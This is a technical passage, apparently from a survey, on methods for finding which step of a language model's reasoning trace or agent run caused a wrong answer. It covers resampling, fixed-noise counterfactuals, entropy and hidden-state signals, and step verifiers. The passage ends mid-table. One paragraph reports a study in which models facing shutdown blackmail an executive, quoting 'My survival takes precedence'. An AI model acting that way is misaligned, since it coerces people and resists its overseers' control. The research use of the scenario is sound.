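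The original failed run shouldn't count among the rollouts that keep the step. Someone chose that run because it failed, so including it would make the step look worse than it is.

Testing every step of a long trace also produces false positives. If none of 144 steps had any effect, about 7 would still have a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero. The largest measured effects are also the most likely to be inflated by chance. A sensible remedy is to use one batch of rollouts to pick the steps most likely to have caused the wrong answer and a fresh batch to measure their effects.

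### Why one successful rerun proves little

One correct rerun after editing a suspicious step does not show that the step caused the wrong answer. If 40 per cent of reruns from that point would succeed without the edit, the new answer may be right by chance.

Suppose a rerun succeeds 40 per cent of the time even when the replaced step was harmless. If someone replaces ten harmless steps in turn, with one rerun each, about four will appear to be the cause, and the chance that at least one will is over 99 per cent. One success is weak evidence even when a real cause exists. If one step in ten is causal, and replacing it raises the success rate to 80 per cent, a successful rerun raises the chance that the replaced step is causal from 10 per cent to only 18.

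A single unchanged answer is weak evidence too. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reverses the logic of the first reasoning step, reruns the system from there, and measures how similar the new answer is to the old one. The procedure tests each edited step with only one new run and doesn't include a comparison run without the edit. In an audit of 30 traces, answers to science questions stayed nearly the same in 96 per cent of cases and answers to mathematical questions in only 20 per cent. Khanzadeh concludes that mathematical answers depend more on the written reasoning. That may be true, but some mathematical answers could have changed on a rerun without the edit, and the audit can't show how many.

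### Measuring every sentence in a trace

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to whole traces. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics questions that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each question, they took one right and one wrong trace and generated 100 rollouts from each sentence. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so a complete analysis of one trace takes about 14,400 rollouts.

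They define the importance of a sentence *S* as a KL divergence between two distributions of final answers:

importance(*S*) = KL( answers when a different sentence replaces *S* ‖ answers when *S* stays )

In the earlier example, 60 per cent of answers are right without the step and 20 per cent with it. If all the wrong answers are the same, the importance is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8), or 0.38. If the percentages were reversed, the step would be helpful and its importance would be 0.33. KL divergence is never negative, so it measures how much a sentence changes the answers but not whether the answers improve. Someone looking for errors also needs the difference in success rates.

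Chance alone also produces some measured importance. If a sentence has no effect and the rollouts divide between two answers, two sets of 100 rollouts will differ slightly, with an average divergence of about 0.01. With sets of 10, the average is roughly 0.1, which is enough to hide many real effects.

The word "different" in the formula matters because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again. Bogdan and colleagues convert each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keep a rollout only if its new sentence is less similar to the old one than the median pair of sentences in their data. This leaves fewer usable rollouts. If only 30 of 100 replacements pass, and 60 per cent of those lead to the right answer, the interval for the effect of 0.40 widens to between 0.21 and 0.59.

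The filter may work badly for arithmetic slips. "7 × 12 = 74" and "7 × 12 = 84" differ by one digit, so their embeddings are probably very close, and the filter would then discard the rollouts that correct the mistake. Comparing the numbers or claims in the two sentences would be safer.

Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that set out a plan, or that express doubt and backtrack, influenced the answer more than sentences that recall facts or do calculations. An older method interrupts the model after each sentence, has it answer at once, and measures how the answers shift. Calculations then appear most important because they let the model answer immediately. But the model's choice of plan may already have determined which calculations it would do, and in that case the choice of plan matters more.

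In one of their traces, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. The share of rollouts that ended in the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal, and the trace ended with 19.

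The model recovered from the idea of 20 bits on this run, but it often didn't on other runs from the same point, so the idea was harmful. If a model corrects a mistake in one trace, that is poor evidence that the mistake was harmless, so traces with right answers are worth searching for mistakes too.

### When a removed idea comes back

Removing a sentence doesn't always remove the idea in it. Suppose the model replaces "7 × 12 = 74" with "First I need the number of pens", and then in 70 per cent of rollouts writes "7 × 12 = 74" one sentence later. If 4 per cent of those rollouts and 96 per cent of the others reach the right answer, the overall success rate is 32 per cent. The measured effect of the sentence is then 28 percentage points (32 minus 4), although the mistake lowers the success rate by 92 points (96 minus 4).

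In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure an idea's *resilience*, meaning how persistently it returns after resampling. They resample from the sentence that expresses the idea, then find the sentence in the new text most similar to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, they resample again from that new sentence. The resilience score is the number of times the idea returns before no new sentence passes the threshold, up to a set limit.

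They then calculate a second kind of importance, using only rollouts in which no sentence similar to the original appears at that point or later. In the pens example, this would compare runs that contain the mistake with runs that never make it, and recover most of the 0.92.

The stricter measure selects rollouts by what happened after the change, and rollouts that avoid an idea may differ in other ways. Some may have taken an easier route that didn't need the multiplication, and the measure would count their success as an effect of the missing sentence. The result describes runs without the idea, which isn't quite the same as the effect of deleting one sentence. Reporting both figures shows the difference.

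Macar and colleagues tested the measure on a fictional scenario in which a model running a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and some models respond with blackmail. They collected 20 blackmailing traces from each of four models and resampled every sentence 100 times. All types of sentence had about the same importance under the ordinary measure. The stricter one gave more importance to sentences that formed the plan, while statements such as "My survival takes precedence" had almost no effect and disappeared after one to four resamplings. The sentence that looks most damning to a reader may therefore have had little effect on the outcome, and the same is presumably true of some conspicuous arithmetic mistakes.

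### Who should write the replacement

Many earlier experiments edited traces by hand. Macar and colleagues object that a model may ignore or correct a sentence it would never have written. They tested this by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. Some were written by hand, and others came from other models or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they resampled the model at the point of insertion until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

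In the blackmail scenario, borrowed and handwritten sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little, while some kinds of resampled sentences reduced it by up to 100 per cent. Macar and colleagues also classified how the model responded in the text just after each insertion, and repeated this on mathematics problems.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: change of plan |
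|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

The advantage of resampling is much less clear in mathematics. Compared with handwritten sentences, resampled ones more often had no effect and less often changed the plan, although their average effect score was slightly higher (3.84 versus 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The figures describe only the 128 characters on either side of the insertion, and the inserted sentences were remarks like "But I'm not sure" rather than corrected calculations.

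Handwritten steps are also needed when the model repeats an error. If it writes "7 × 12 = 74" every time, resampling reproduces the mistake, so both sets of rollouts fail equally often and the step appears to have no influence. Replacing it by hand with "7 × 12 = 84" shows that its influence is large. The correct step has to come from an outside source, such as a calculator, a person or a stronger model. When errors vary between samples, the model's own alternatives are a better choice because they show what it would have done.

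### Holding the random choices fixed

Resampling shows how often a step leads to failure. It doesn't show whether a particular run would have succeeded without the step, because each rollout uses new random draws. Testing that requires changing the step and reusing the random draws from the original run.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a form of sampling called *Gumbel-max*. For each possible token *t*, the software draws a random number *g*(*t*) = −log(−log *u*), where *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest value of

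log *p*(*t*) + *g*(*t*)

This picks each token with exactly its probability *p*(*t*), like ordinary sampling. All the randomness is in the numbers *g*(*t*), called the noise, which don't depend on the text. One can therefore edit the text, let the model calculate new probabilities, and add the same noise as before.

Chatzi and colleagues give an example with two tokens. Token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the software picks A. After an edit earlier in the text, the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. The software would pick B 30 per cent of the time if it drew fresh noise, but it always picks A again if it reuses the original noise. This is because A wins whenever B's noise exceeds A's by less than log(*p*(A)/*p*(B)). The edit raises that limit from log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Since A won the first time, the difference in noise was below 0.41, so it is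 also below 0.85.

More generally, another token can replace the original only if its probability has grown relative to the original's. Chatzi and colleagues call this property *counterfactual stability*. It rules out changes caused only by new random sampling.

Storing the noise for every token in the vocabulary would take a lot of memory, so their software stores the state of the random number generator at each position and recreates the noise from it. In tests with two 8-billion-parameter models and 2,000 prompts, replacing one token and replaying the noise gave text closer to the original than replacing it and sampling with new noise. The texts still diverged, though. In one short story, changing a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve left the opening the same but changed the ending from sad to happy.

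Often only the text has been saved, without the noise. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) show how to draw noise that could have produced the text. At each position, they first draw the winning total, log *p* + *g*, for the token that appears in the text. They then draw totals for all the other tokens, limited to values below the winning total. Subtracting each token's log probability from its total gives its noise.

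Suppose the text contains A, which had a probability of 0.6, while B had a probability of 0.4. The first draw might give A a total of 0.30, and the second might give B a total of −0.50. Subtracting their log probabilities, log 0.6 and log 0.4, leaves noise of 0.81 for A and 0.42 for B. Many other pairs of noise values would also have produced A, so one has to repeat the procedure and see how often the edited run succeeds. The method also requires the probability of every token.

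In the pens problem, one would change 74 to 84, replay the same noise and see whether the model reaches 5. It helps if the new step has the same number of tokens as the old one. Each noise value is tied to a position in the text, so one extra token would pair every later choice with noise from a different token.

Shared noise can also make resampling more precise. Suppose 100 sets of noise give 20 right answers with the step and 60 without it, and every set that gives a right answer with the step also gives one without it. Removing the step then raises accuracy by 0.40, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.30 to 0.50. With separate random numbers, the interval would be 0.28 to 0.52. The gain is modest even in this favourable case, and it shrinks as the two texts diverge.

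### Objections to fixed noise

The choice of Gumbel noise is an assumption. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two ways of sampling can give every token the same probability but different results for what would have happened after an edit. Because the probabilities are the same, we can't tell which is right by drawing more samples.

A simple alternative is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draw one random number and pick the token whose segment contains it. If tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, a draw of 0.55 picks B. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, the same draw picks A, even though B has become more likely and its probability relative to A's hasn't changed. Gumbel-max would still pick B.

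If a developer's software uses Gumbel-max and has stored its noise, the replay describes what that software would have done. For text from an unknown sampler, the result depends on a convention. Ravfogel and colleagues defend theirs as simple and long used in models of human choice. Chatzi and colleagues note that later researchers have questioned whether stability is always desirable, and that common settings that exclude unlikely tokens remove the guarantee of stability, though the replayed text stayed closer to the original in their tests.

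Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that the method favours the original token whether or not it still makes sense. In the two-token example, if the probabilities of A and B change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, fresh sampling picks A 40 per cent of the time, but replaying the noise that originally produced A picks it again 67 per cent of the time.

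Replaying the noise can give absurd results when the same token means something different in the new context. In Pona and colleagues' example, a player in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In a second scene the player meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Replaying the noise makes option 2 more likely because the player picked it before, even though hiding was cautious and confronting the lion is reckless.

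They propose comparing meanings instead. Their method labels the original action, here as "cautious", estimates how likely each label is in the changed situation given the original label, and favours actions that fit the likely labels. It needs only samples from the model. In a test on 250 short biographies, they altered the model GPT-2 XL to write about women instead of men and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. The most likely profession changed in 4 per cent of cases with their method and 40 per cent with token-level replay. In a test with the same model on the emotion in online comments, the figures were 2 and 32 per cent.

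The comparison is somewhat circular, since the method is designed to preserve the same label that the test checks. This also makes it risky for tracing errors. If the label were the final answer, the method would pull the edited run towards the original wrong answer and make the step look harmless. Using a label such as the solution strategy would avoid this. For most work on errors, plain resampling seems better, because it doesn't require assumptions about how the noise works and the success rate after a step usually matters more than the outcome of one run.

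### Cheaper estimates without rollouts

Generating thousands of rollouts for one trace takes too much compute for routine use. Another approach uses less compute by removing a step and measuring how the probability of the existing text changes, without generating new text.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method of this kind, AttriCoT. It deletes each sentence of the question and the trace in turn and runs the model once over what remains. For every later sentence, it records the average log probability of the tokens as originally written. A linear model then estimates how much each sentence contributed to each later one. A trace of 144 sentences takes roughly 150 passes, compared with 14,400 rollouts.

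To test AttriCoT's scores, Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked sentences and measured how far the probability of a later sentence fell. They compared the results with those of a method from *Thought Anchors* that hides one sentence at a time from the model's attention. On grade-school problems, with four reasoning models, the total fall was 3 to 19 per cent larger with AttriCoT than with the better version of that method. On logic puzzles, the two methods performed almost equally well. Wei and colleagues didn't compare AttriCoT with full resampling. The test also rewards a method for predicting the same kind of quantity that AttriCoT estimates.

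The scores show which steps depend on which, not whether the steps are correct. Deleting "7 × 12 = 74" makes "74 − 59 = 15" much less likely, just as deleting "7 × 12 = 84" makes "84 − 59 = 25" less likely, so a faulty chain can look the same as a sound one. The scores could still save work, because someone could trace the dependencies back from a wrong answer and resample only the steps that feed into it. However, *Thought Anchors* reports an average rank correlation of only 0.20 between its attention-hiding scores and its resampling scores, which suggests some caution.

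Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use another shortcut. They slightly change the numbers in a step, ask the model for an immediate answer and measure how much the probability of its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The second test helps when a trace contains the same result twice, since altering one copy may have no effect while the other remains. The step's score is the average size of the two changes in probability.

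By this measure, many steps hardly matter. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35 per cent of the steps written by the large model Kimi K2.6 and nearly 60 per cent of those written by Qwen3.6 35B scored 0.005 or less. Another model kept most of its accuracy when the lower-scoring half of the steps was deleted. A false step picked at random from a trace may therefore have had little effect on the answer.

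Zhao and colleagues wanted to measure how much a model uses each step, so their score ignores whether a change helps or harms. The score also relies on immediate answers, so it has the weakness that Bogdan and colleagues found in that approach and may miss the importance of an early plan. Low scores can help narrow down which steps might have caused the wrong answer, but confirming that a particular step did requires rollouts.

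### The decisive error in a long agent run

An *agent* is a model that does a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code, and reading the results. Its runs may have hundreds of steps, and a mistake near the start can go many steps before it causes a visible failure. Researchers call the search for the source of a failure *failure attribution*.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure, and tests predictions of it on 184 failed runs that annotators had labelled. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that such labels are expensive and often ambiguous, and that language models used as judges can be unreliable on long runs. A high score on labelled runs shows agreement with the annotators, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have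 succeeded without the labelled step. Finding that out requires running the agent again, as the title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step with the same model and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This takes repeated replays, so the result doesn't rely on one lucky rerun. The method also includes a rule for handling changes in later steps, since a replay from step 3 regenerates every step after it and may succeed because step 15 went better. Its validation used artificial failures with known causes, so it is less certain how well the method finds the causes of natural failures.

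Errors can also hide each other's effects. Suppose a run on the pens problem writes 7 × 12 = 74 and later divides by 4 instead of 5. Correcting either mistake alone still gives a wrong answer, so testing them separately would make both look harmless. If correcting both raises the success rate from 0 to 90 per cent, each mistake has a Shapley value of 0.45. This value is the average contribution of correcting that mistake, taken over every order of correction. *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values for such cases. Bogdan and colleagues list the same problem as a limitation of their own method, describing it as several causes that would each be enough.

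*CausalFlow* (2026) looks for small repairs that turn a failed run into a success, and saves each wrong step with its corrected version as training material. Such a repair is more useful than a blame score because it shows what the agent should have done. But a single flip from failure to success has the weakness described earlier. The repair counts as evidence only if both it and the original step are replayed several times and the repair succeeds clearly more often.

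An experiment on web-search agents shows how much such a comparison matters. *ToolAnchor* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 failed runs on text searches and 100 on image searches. A stronger "teacher" model picked a round where a different decision might have led to success, then wrote a new thought and action using only what the agent had seen by then. The original agent continued from there and, separately, from the unchanged context.

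| Where the agent resumed | Text search | Image search |
|---|---|---|
| Original context | 4% | 11% |
| Context revised by GPT-5 | 6% | 17% |
| Context revised by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 23% |

About 11 of the 23 successes on image searches would probably have happened anyway, but without the unchanged runs, all 23 might look like repaired errors. If each percentage comes from one attempt per failed run, the 95 per cent interval for Gemini's improvement is about 2 to 22 percentage points on image searches and about −2 to 12 on text searches. The improvement on image searches is therefore probably real, but the one on text searches may be due to chance.

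Even a real improvement doesn't prove that the teacher found the decisive error, because the teacher is a more capable model and a better decision at almost any round might have helped. Having the teacher rewrite a randomly chosen round in each failed run would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right round.

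## Reading signs of error from a single reasoning trace

Sometimes the budget allows only one run. The token probabilities from that run show where one token had nearly all the probability and where it was spread across several, but users can't always see them. When Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models for *How Language Models Fail*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Claude models returned none.

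### Three measures for each token

Grünefeld and colleagues calculate three measures at every token. The first two are the entropy over the whole vocabulary and *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the token the model wrote. The table shows both for their three examples, which assume a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Probabilities of the next token | Entropy | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
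| One token has 0.95, and 49,999 share the rest | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| One token has 0.15, and 1,000 share the rest | 6.29 | 0.13 |
| Two tokens have 0.5 each | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Entropy is about the same in the top and bottom rows, although one token dominates in the top row and two are tied in the bottom row. The second measure separates these cases, but it gives a token with a probability of 0.05 the same score as one with a probability of 0.95, so when sampling picks an unlikely token, the choice looks confident.

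The third measure estimates how much *p* depends on the model's exact weights. Adding a small random number with standard deviation σ to every weight gives *p* a variance of approximately σ² times the sum of the squared slopes of *p* with respect to each weight. Grünefeld and colleagues use that sum as the score. For a model with two weights and slopes of 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 0.25, and random changes of about 0.01 in the weights would move *p* by about 0.005. *TokUR*, which alters the weights at random, estimates a related quantity.

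Grünefeld and colleagues call the first two measures "aleatoric" and the third "epistemic".

### How the measures change along a trace

They summarize each measure across a whole trace with five numbers: its averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to its values, and how closely the values follow that line. They do this for both the next token and the model's final answer, which makes 30 numbers per trace. They then train a simple classifier on marked traces to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right.

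The table gives the classifier's AUROC for five small models on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. For comparison, it includes *self-certainty*, which measures how far the token distributions are from uniform and can be computed without marked traces.

| Model | GSM8K, classifier | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, classifier | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
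| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The classifier works fairly well on the word problems, but on the logic puzzles it exceeds 0.7 only for the largest model and is close to guessing for two others. Most of the 30 numbers add little. For Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, the classifier reaches 0.79 using only the five that describe next-token entropy.

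On GSM8K, the AUROC reached 0.801 after 300 tokens. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that software could use this to abandon a bad trace early. But solutions to grade-school problems are often not much longer than 300 tokens, so the warning may come late.

Most of the measures were higher throughout incorrect traces and usually fell less steeply than on correct ones. (The paper's abstract also describes a steeper decline on correct traces, but its discussion states the reverse.) *ERR+* (2026) also found that entropy fell more sharply on correct traces, across several reasoning models. But in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), which tested models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on AIME problems, entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions. The slope is therefore not a dependable sign of error.

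Average entropy has better support as a sign of error. Hard questions could raise both entropy and the error rate, so a fair test compares answers to the same question. In *REWIND* (2026), which compared repeated answers to competition mathematics problems, wrong answers had higher average entropy than right ones on 88 per cent of the questions compared. Across all responses, average entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the highest single entropy value in a response.

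### What the labels mean here

The "aleatoric" scores were generally higher on wrong traces than on correct ones. The "epistemic" score was higher for the next token but lower for the final answer. Grünefeld and colleagues mention only the lower final-answer score in their discussion. They take this to mean that the training data support the wrong answer well, even though the steps leading to it have less support.

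A high "aleatoric" score on a wrong trace means that the model also gave substantial probability to tokens it didn't choose. The score can't measure spread in the true answers, as "aleatoric" usually implies, because every question in both sets has one right answer. If it rises on wrong traces, it must reflect something about the model. Random sampling didn't cause the errors either, because Grünefeld and colleagues used greedy decoding.

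The "epistemic" score may be low simply because the model gives the answer very little probability at that point, as it might early in a trace that later goes wrong, rather than because of support from the training data. When a model divides its probability between two answers, the slope of one answer's probability *p* with respect to any weight contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*). That factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99, so the score can be low at either extreme.

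### What a high-entropy token marks

Most tokens in a trace have almost no entropy. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), about half of them had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.67. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) analysed 45.9 million tokens from models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and found that the 60 per cent with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. The high-entropy tokens were mainly words that link one part of the reasoning to the next. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems" were especially common among them.

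A word like this can begin a mistake, but it can also mark a choice between two good wordings or two sound methods. In the pens problem, a model might be evenly split between opening a sentence with "So" and with "Then", which gives an entropy of 0.69. It might then write "7 × 12 = 74", giving the wrong digit a probability of 99 per cent, which makes the entropy about 0.06. A reader looking for high entropy would notice the harmless choice and miss the error. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) noted that some low-entropy tokens in its examples were confident false statements.

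Grünefeld and colleagues describe two traces that show how hard peaks in uncertainty are to interpret. The traces come from two versions of a dice problem, which asks how much more likely an event with a probability of 50 per cent is than one with a probability of 25 per cent. Qwen 3 calculates both probabilities correctly each time and considers giving their difference or their ratio. In one trace it chooses the difference and gives the expected answer, 25 per cent. In the other it chooses the ratio and answers 200 per cent, and the uncertainty there rises to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding tokens.

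The correct trace also has a peak where the model chooses the difference. The largest peaks in both traces come at the very start and at the heading before the final answer, where they probably reflect formatting. The question's phrase "how much more likely" arguably allows a ratio as well as a difference, so the peak in the incorrect trace may come from the ambiguous question as much as from faulty reasoning.

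### Entropy where the reasoning goes wrong

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for the point where a solution first fails. They split a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to competition mathematics problems into segments at the blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid, and people checked its judgments. They marked the start of a failure wherever an invalid segment followed a valid one.

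Average entropy rose sharply at these points and was higher in invalid segments generally. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) similarly found that, in tasks that repeat a simple step many times, wrong predictions had higher entropy than right ones at the positions where key errors occur. These are averages over known errors, so they don't show how many high-entropy points are harmless.

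More than 85 per cent of the failures that Zhu and colleagues found began in the first 30 per cent of the trace. This may be partly because wrong traces run longer. Suppose a solution would normally have 20 segments and the model goes wrong at the tenth. If it then continues to segment 50, the error falls 20 per cent of the way through instead of halfway.

They also resampled from the last valid segment. In more than 20 per cent of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so those failures weren't inevitable at that point. Measuring how much the next step contributed would require comparing success rates with and without it, as in the resampling tests described earlier.

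Zhu and colleagues used these findings to build GUARD, a method that intervenes while the model is writing. When the first token of a new paragraph has higher entropy than 90 per cent of the tokens so far, GUARD tries three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. One is the model's own, and the others begin with "Wait," and "Let me reconsider:". A separate rule ends the reasoning if the model hesitates when its token budget has nearly run out.

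GUARD raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 61.8 to 71.3 per cent with the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ, and from 51.3 to 59.8 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the rule for late hesitation, the smaller model scored 53.0 per cent. Most of that model's gain therefore depended on ending the reasoning in time, so the results are weak evidence that entropy located the errors.

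### Internal states and the effect of length

For each token position, the network updates a list of numbers called the *hidden state* layer by layer, then converts the final version into token probabilities. Different hidden states can produce the same probabilities, so the hidden state may contain signs of error that the probabilities lack.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty from the hidden state without using answers labelled right or wrong. For words that express doubt or certainty, they calculate the direction in the hidden state that makes each word more likely. They then subtract the certainty directions from the doubt directions to get one direction each for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. At the end of the reasoning, they measure how well the hidden state lines up with these four directions and multiply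 the result by the trace's average token entropy.

Braun and colleagues tested this score on larger reasoning models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small) than the earlier studies of trace shape and failure onset had used. The questions covered general knowledge, graduate-level subjects and olympiad mathematics. Because wrong traces tend to be longer, they also sorted the responses into ten groups by length and calculated the AUROC within each group. The table gives averages over the three models.

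| Score | What it needs | AUROC, all responses | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | One run | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average token entropy | One run | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| *TokUR* | One run and five extra passes | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| U-Space score | One run and the hidden state | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Token count predicted errors slightly better than entropy did, but not among responses of similar length. In that comparison, *TokUR* also lost much of its advantage, while average entropy lost very little. Length may also have helped Grünefeld and colleagues' classifier, because the same total fall in entropy has a gentler slope when spread over more tokens.

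The U-Space score was still the best in both comparisons, but it beat plain entropy by only about 0.03 to 0.04. Adding one of the directions to the hidden state could make a model hesitate even on simple questions, which is evidence that the directions affect what the model writes. The main tests don't show whether the method can tell an ambiguous question from a reasoning error, even though one direction is named "ambiguity", because they measured only how well the combined score predicts wrong answers. The token-by-token reading also divides every token among the four kinds of doubt, even when there is little doubt.

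*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* compares four stages of a model's computation: the updates that individual parts of the network make to the hidden state, the hidden state, the token probabilities, and the meanings of sampled answers. It trains probes to predict errors on short factual and multiple-choice questions, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.871 with meanings alone and rose to 0.884 with token probabilities added, 0.908 with the hidden state also added, and 0.910 with all four. For the other two models, AUROC rose by less than 0.02 in total.

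The hidden state helped most with confident errors, which entropy tends to miss. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that probes on a model's activations detect repeated errors better than semantic entropy does. However, every probe in the comparison also used information from 20 sampled answers, so the figures show what internal states add to repeated sampling. A probe using only a single run might do worse.

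### Early commitment and persistent doubt

Thoria and colleagues argue that the most useful part of a trace depends on how the model fails. In a *committed failure*, the model settles on a wrong path early, so the opening tokens are the most informative. In *persistent uncertainty*, it never settles, and every further token helps predict the failure.

To tell these apart, they calculate the average and maximum of five token measures, including entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They do this for the whole trace and for openings of 128 to 2,048 tokens, and train a classifier on each. If an opening predicts failure better than the whole trace, they class the failures as committed. They measure prediction by the area under the *precision-recall curve*, which is high when failures get higher scores than successes. Random guessing gives an area equal to the failure rate, rather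 than 0.5.

They classed 14 of 23 cases as committed and 9 as persistent. Each case paired a model with a set of questions or part of one. The models ranged from 2 billion parameters to Qwen3.5 122B and included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma 4 31B on programming problems was among the clearest committed cases. Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics was the clearest persistent case, where prediction improved steadily as the opening grew. GPT-OSS 20B failed in both ways, showing committed failures on competition mathematics and persistent uncertainty on GSM8K.

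The evidence for two distinct processes is weaker than Thoria and colleagues' counts suggest. They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, including all 14 committed ones. But they class a case as committed only if an opening beats the whole trace, so those 14 could not have contradicted the prediction. Picking the best of several openings also makes a small advantage likely by chance, and the pooled advantage was only 0.013. Even a real advantage might arise because later tokens dilute a useful average. Resampling from the supposed point of commitment would be a more direct test.

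The study also compared one run with fifteen, using three models on GPQA-Diamond. The single-run measures scored about 0.42, and agreement between runs scored about 0.78. Combining them added 0.026 to 0.045, which could be due to chance for any one model. The gain was smallest for Gemma 4 31B, the only one of the three with committed failures, although the theory predicts that single-run measures help most there.

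Braun and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference between average entropy from one run and semantic entropy from ten. They used different models, questions and measures, and multiple-choice answers like those in GPQA are unusually easy to compare across runs. The amount of information one run provides probably depends on the task.

A single run can still help someone decide whether to do more. With Gemma 4 31B, Thoria and colleagues could skip the extra runs on the 30 per cent of questions with the lowest predicted risk and miss almost no failures. With the two Qwen models, they could safely skip about 20 per cent. The method worked only after they removed the text following the final answer, and setting the cut-off requires marked questions of the same kind. According to *REWIND*, a new attempt may also be more likely to correct errors with higher entropy, so the extra runs would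 go to the questions where they are most useful. Confident errors would probably receive a low predicted risk, and extra runs would probably not reveal them either.

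## Training a step verifier on labels that are not mostly noise

A step verifier learns from reasoning traces in which each step has a label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It gives every step a score *s* between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its parameters to lower the average of

−[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

where *y* is the label. For a group of steps that the verifier can't tell apart, the best score under this rule is the share of them with the label 1. If 83 per cent of certain wrong steps have that label, a well-trained verifier will score them at 0.83. Adding more steps with the same kind of label won't change this.

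### Labels from rollouts

Labelling steps by hand is slow, so many developers make several rollouts from the end of each step and have a program check the final answers against the known one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to turn the results into a label. The *soft label* is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one rollout reaches it and 0 if none does.

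Both can be badly wrong. Suppose the model repairs a wrong step, such as "7 × 12 = 74", in 20 per cent of rollouts, while a sound step on a much harder problem leads to the right answer in only 10 per cent, because the model usually makes a mistake later. If each rollout succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that a step gets a hard label of 1 from *n* rollouts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Step | Average soft label | Chance of a false hard label, 8 rollouts | Chance of a false hard label, 32 rollouts |
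|---|---|---|---|
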